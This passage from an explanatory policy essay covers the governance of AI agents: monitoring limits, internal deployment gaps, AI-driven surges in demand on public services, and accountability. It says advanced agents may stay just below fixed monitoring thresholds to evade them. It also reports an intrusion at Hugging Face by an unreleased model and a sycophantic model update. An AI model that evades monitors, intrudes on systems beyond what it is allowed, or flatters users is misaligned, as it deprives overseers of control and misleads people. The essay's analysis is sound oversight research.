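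*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also recommends real-time monitoring but warns that advanced agents are likely to stay just below any fixed limit. If a bank paused transfers whenever withdrawals passed $50 million an hour, for example, agents could keep the total at $49 million. The paper therefore proposes limits that change and that market participants can't see. These would be harder to evade, but honest businesses would also be less able to tell when a payment might not go through.

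Somebody also has to operate the monitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an organisation may see everything its own agents do yet miss a pattern that extends across many organisations. The report recommends shared monitoring, shared incident reporting and a waiting period before transactions become final. In the bank example, a day's wait would give staff time to respond, but it would also delay customers who urgently needed their money. These measures work where organisations have agreed on common rules. The open internet may have no such agreement and no central authority to enforce one.

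### Use inside the company

OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. Public monitoring cannot cover internal use either, because outsiders have no data on it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies may test models less systematically before using them internally than before releasing them, which could leave safeguards too weak for what the models can do. The paper acknowledges that this is speculative, since outsiders know little about companies' internal practices.

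Slow harm can also begin in the code a company uses to train its models. An AI system might make 10,000 changes to that code over a few months. If reviewers miss a harmful flaw in one change in a thousand, the code will contain ten such flaws before the company has a new model to test. Tests of that model might show that something was wrong without showing which changes caused it.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of release because companies can use their most capable systems to speed up research and so shape later products. It adds that public scrutiny often leads companies to improve released systems. Users quickly noticed that a GPT-4o update was sycophantic, for instance, but if an internal research assistant were encouraging bad ideas, only employees could notice.

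Internal use has some safety advantages. The users are fewer and more expert, and the company can record everything the model does. The company could also test each model before employees use it, and give outside evaluators the access that Amodei has proposed.

This remedy is weak because the starting point is hard to define. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that the boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear, so a company might describe everyday use of a model as research and avoid the obligations. Models also keep changing during training, so a test from last month may not apply to this week's version. Evaluators also depend on the company to decide what they may examine, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the July intrusion.

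### A total that nobody answers for

Some harm comes from the combined lawful use of many companies' products. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examines 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and identifies 84 instances in which a surge in demand strained a public service and officials or other credible sources attributed the surge to AI. For example, some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI.

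In almost all cases, language models wrote the text and people handled the rest of the process. The cases show how individual requests can add up, but not yet how autonomous agents might do the same within hours. Schmitz and colleagues can't establish that AI caused the surges, and only some of the surges they plotted began around the release of ChatGPT. Not every extra request is harmful, since some people are getting help they always had a right to.

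Responsibility is hard to assign even if AI is the cause. A court might normally receive 100 claims a week and be able to handle 120. If five companies' chatbots each lead to ten more claims a week, the court receives 150 and its backlog grows by 30 a week. If any one company withdrew its chatbot, the court would still receive 140, so each company could truthfully say that the backlog would have grown without it. Each claimant also has a right to go to court.

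The court could charge a fee or limit how many claims a person can submit. Schmitz and colleagues find that past experience suggests governments can stop most such surges by reducing demand or increasing capacity. Fees are among the fastest measures, but they may exclude people who can't afford them. Limiting the number of claims does little if AI makes each claim longer and more complicated. Hiring staff or redesigning the service would preserve access but take longer.

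Großmann wants the people and organisations that deploy AI agents, or give them resources, to remain identifiable and accountable. This would help if an agent committed fraud, but much less with the court's backlog, because identifying every claimant and chatbot would reveal only lawful acts. Großmann also recommends that developers and public institutions work together when agents overwhelm a service, but any developer that expected the others to solve the problem could save money by doing nothing.

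Finding someone responsible may become harder as agents build tools for one another. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that provide tools to AI agents. The share of these servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that finds a product-comparison tool in a public directory. If the tool gave biased results, there might be no review board to remove it and nowhere for the buyer to complain.

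*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) suggests making access to a shared service depend on contributing to it. In its example, organisations that use AI to write scientific papers would earn credits by reviewing other papers and spend them to submit their own. This would tie the number of submissions to the amount of reviewing without anyone having to prove which company had caused the overload. But organisations might write superficial reviews or trade favours, and newcomers might struggle to earn their first credits. The paper proposes reviewing the reviews, which would add to the work. Somebody would also have to track credits across all journals, or an organisation could spend the same ones twice.
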